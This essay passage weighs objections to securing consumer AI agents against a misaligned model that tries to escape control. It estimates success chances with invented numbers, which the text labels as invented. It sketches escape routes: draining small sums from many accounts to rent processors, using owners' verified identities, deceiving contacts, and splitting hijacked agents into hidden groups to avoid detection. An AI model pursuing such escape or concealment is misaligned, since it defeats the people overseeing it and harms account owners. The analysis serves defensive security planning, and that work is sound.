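A model powerful enough to escape the control of governments and AI companies could presumably break into well-protected systems. If so, the security of consumer agents would make little difference to it.

Security weaknesses matter because there will probably be models between harmless and unstoppable that can get past a one-letter password but can't break into a bank. Renting a server and installing software on it takes fairly ordinary technical skill, while breaking into a well-defended company takes expert skill. Weak security lowers the capability a misaligned model needs, so a loss of control could happen earlier, when people have had less time to prepare.

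The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each is the chance that a misaligned model escapes human control if it tries, using consumer agents where they help.

| Model | Agents insecure | Agents secured | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1% | 0.1% | None |
| Middling | 10% | 4% | 6 percentage points |
| Very strong | 90% | 88% | 2 percentage points |

Security makes the most difference against the mid-strength model, cutting its chance of success by more than half. The weak model fails whatever anyone does, and the very strong model has many other ways to succeed.

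How much security reduces the overall risk depends on how capable the model making the attempt is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it is weak, an 18% chance that it is middling and a 2% chance that it is very strong. The chance of success is then 3.7% with insecure agents and 2.6% with secured ones, so security removes about 30% of the risk. If there is instead a 90% chance that the model is very strong and a 10% chance that it is middling, security lowers the chance of success only from 82% to 79.6%, or by about 3%. People who expect the first dangerous model to be extremely capable therefore have a good reason to care less about consumer agents.

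The result that security matters most for the middling model also depends on assuming that a very strong model can get around security or do without the agents. Security cuts the middling model's chance of success from 10% to 4%, or from one success for every nine failures to one for every 24. If security cut the very strong model's odds by the same factor, that model's chance would fall from 90% to 77%, a drop of 13 points compared with the middling model's six.

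A very strong model could probably get around defences that rely on another model noticing a trick. It would have more trouble with defences that limit what a hijacked agent can do, such as OpenClaw's sandbox, and no model can use a cancelled access token. But neither measure would stop a very strong model that could get money and computing power elsewhere.

If a middling model made 20 independent attempts, it would have an 88% chance of at least one success against insecure agents and a 56% chance against secured ones. On average, the first success would come on the 10th attempt against insecure agents and the 25th against secured ones, so security would mainly delay it. That delay could still be very valuable, because real attempts aren't independent. Each failure that somebody notices gives defenders a chance to fix the weakness before the next attempt.

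Models may also improve so fast that their abilities are middling only briefly. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 14 weeks after K3, and the score on its test rose from a third to four fifths. If success in real attacks rose as quickly, the period in which security mattered most might last only months. That would leave little time to replace the defaults on millions of installations, so the work would have to start before that period began.

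However, the middling models won't disappear when stronger ones arrive. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so copies could keep probing neglected agents for years. Defenders would have better models by then, but the owners of neglected agents are the least likely to use them.

None of this helps if a vendor unknowingly installs a misaligned model in its own agent, because the model would already have the permissions owners gave the agent. The useful protections then are limits on what any model can do without approval and the vendor's ability to switch back quickly to an older model.

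Better security could also encourage owners to take more risks, such as connecting their bank accounts to agents as well as their calendars. A takeover would then be less likely to succeed but would give the AI access to more, and the hypothetical 4% could rise back towards 10%.

### Is the danger mainly inside AI companies?

A misaligned model inside an AI company could have access to the company's code, its computing power and perhaps the training of the next model. Few consumer accounts offer anything comparable. A model that escaped would have to compete with companies that have far more processors. Anthropic's August risk report also treats use inside the company as the more likely source of catastrophic harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got into OpenAI's research cluster without going through anyone's email account.

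This is a strong reason to put AI companies first. Consumer agents still matter, though, because a model inside a company could use them to gain a foothold outside, much as OpenAI's agents kept one on another company's cloud service. If a company discovered that its internal model was misaligned and shut it down, copies or instructions stored in other people's accounts might survive, and the company would have to find them without knowing how many there were.

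Rogue agents outside the AI companies would matter much more if the companies deliberately slowed AI development. A pause is meant to give people time to solve safety problems, and it would work less well if copies of a dangerous model kept running and improving on computers that the companies didn't control. But governments that could agree on a pause could probably also agree to restrict the supply of processors, which would limit the copies.

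Consumer agents are also less separate from AI companies than the objection implies. A model that took over OpenAI or Google from the inside might reach millions of personal accounts through the tokens and logged-in sessions the company holds, without hijacking any agent. A model that hijacked consumer agents could also use them to get into an AI company, because the company's staff have personal email, and a message from a colleague's real account would be a good way to deceive them.

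The objection is partly about where to spend money on security. If the danger starts inside the companies, locking down the servers where vendors keep customers' tokens is probably more useful than asking each customer to choose stricter settings.

### What are a million personal accounts worth?

Most personal accounts control nothing important, and their owners can usually get them back. Even the Conficker worm, which infected millions of computers, was eventually used to sell fake antivirus software, so it is unclear how access to people's email and shopping accounts would give a model lasting power.

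Money is the easiest part to estimate. If a model took $10 from each of a million accounts, it would have $10 million. Air and colleagues say a suitable processor rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so this would pay for about 570 to 1,140 processors for a year. Each could run one copy of a small open-weight model such as Qwen3.6-27B. This is tiny compared with an AI company's computing power, but a thousand copies in different countries would be hard to eliminate. A hard spending cap would not stop a $10 charge, but the model would have to collect the money before banks noticed a million similar payments.

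A misaligned AI might gain more from users' real identities than from their money. Bengio and colleagues found that agents trying to rent computing power struggled with identity checks. A hijacked agent may have access to an account that has already passed those checks. This advantage is limited because some companies rent out processors with hardly any checks.

A model could also use the identities to persuade people, as Emotet's operators did with stolen conversations. Unlike Emotet, it could read years of correspondence and write a different message to each contact. Nobody has tested how well this would work through hijacked consumer agents, and it would probably work much less well once people heard about it.

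Having many accounts could help the model most by concealing its activity. A single server that rents processors, moves money and writes to strangers would attract attention. If thousands of agents each did a small part of this from their owners' usual accounts, investigators would see only ordinary activity in each one. The model could also divide the agents into groups that had no contact with each other, so finding one group would not expose the others.

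But the access is useful only while the model is using it, and using it leaves evidence. The more accounts the model uses, the greater the chance that someone notices a strange payment or asks a friend about an odd message. A model that uses its access sparingly can stay hidden longer but achieves less. Personal accounts would therefore be most useful as temporary support for something else, such as buying computing power or getting into a more important system. The objection is right that they would give little lasting power on their own.

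### Does alarm about agents distract from larger problems?

People who worry about loss of control have limited time and influence. Policymakers who hear that the danger lies in email permissions might regulate those permissions and neglect the testing of new models. A few more false alarms like the warnings about Conficker could also make people ignore a correct warning.

The usual reply is that securing consumer agents is worthwhile because it stops criminals, even if no model ever becomes misaligned. Security work and research on whether models have hidden goals are also mostly done by different people, so a developer who turns on OpenClaw's sandbox by default isn't taking time away from that research.

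This reply works well for the easiest fixes but is weaker for those that take more effort, because there is little evidence so far that criminals have used consumer agents' email and payment permissions. If losses are small, preventing them doesn't save much. One OpenClaw owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, or about 120 to 180 hours a year. Few people would accept that to prevent a theft that their bank might refund. The sandbox takes much less effort, although it interferes with some tasks.

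Protections against criminals also overlap only partly with protections against a misaligned model. Stronger passwords, sandboxes, expiring permissions and extra checks on new payees help against both. The threat of crime gives a vendor much less reason to tell owners when it changes the model, to let an outside company cancel the agent's tokens, or to watch for copies of its own model working together. Those measures guard against the vendor's own mistake, so they are hard to justify to anyone who dismisses the risk of misalignment.
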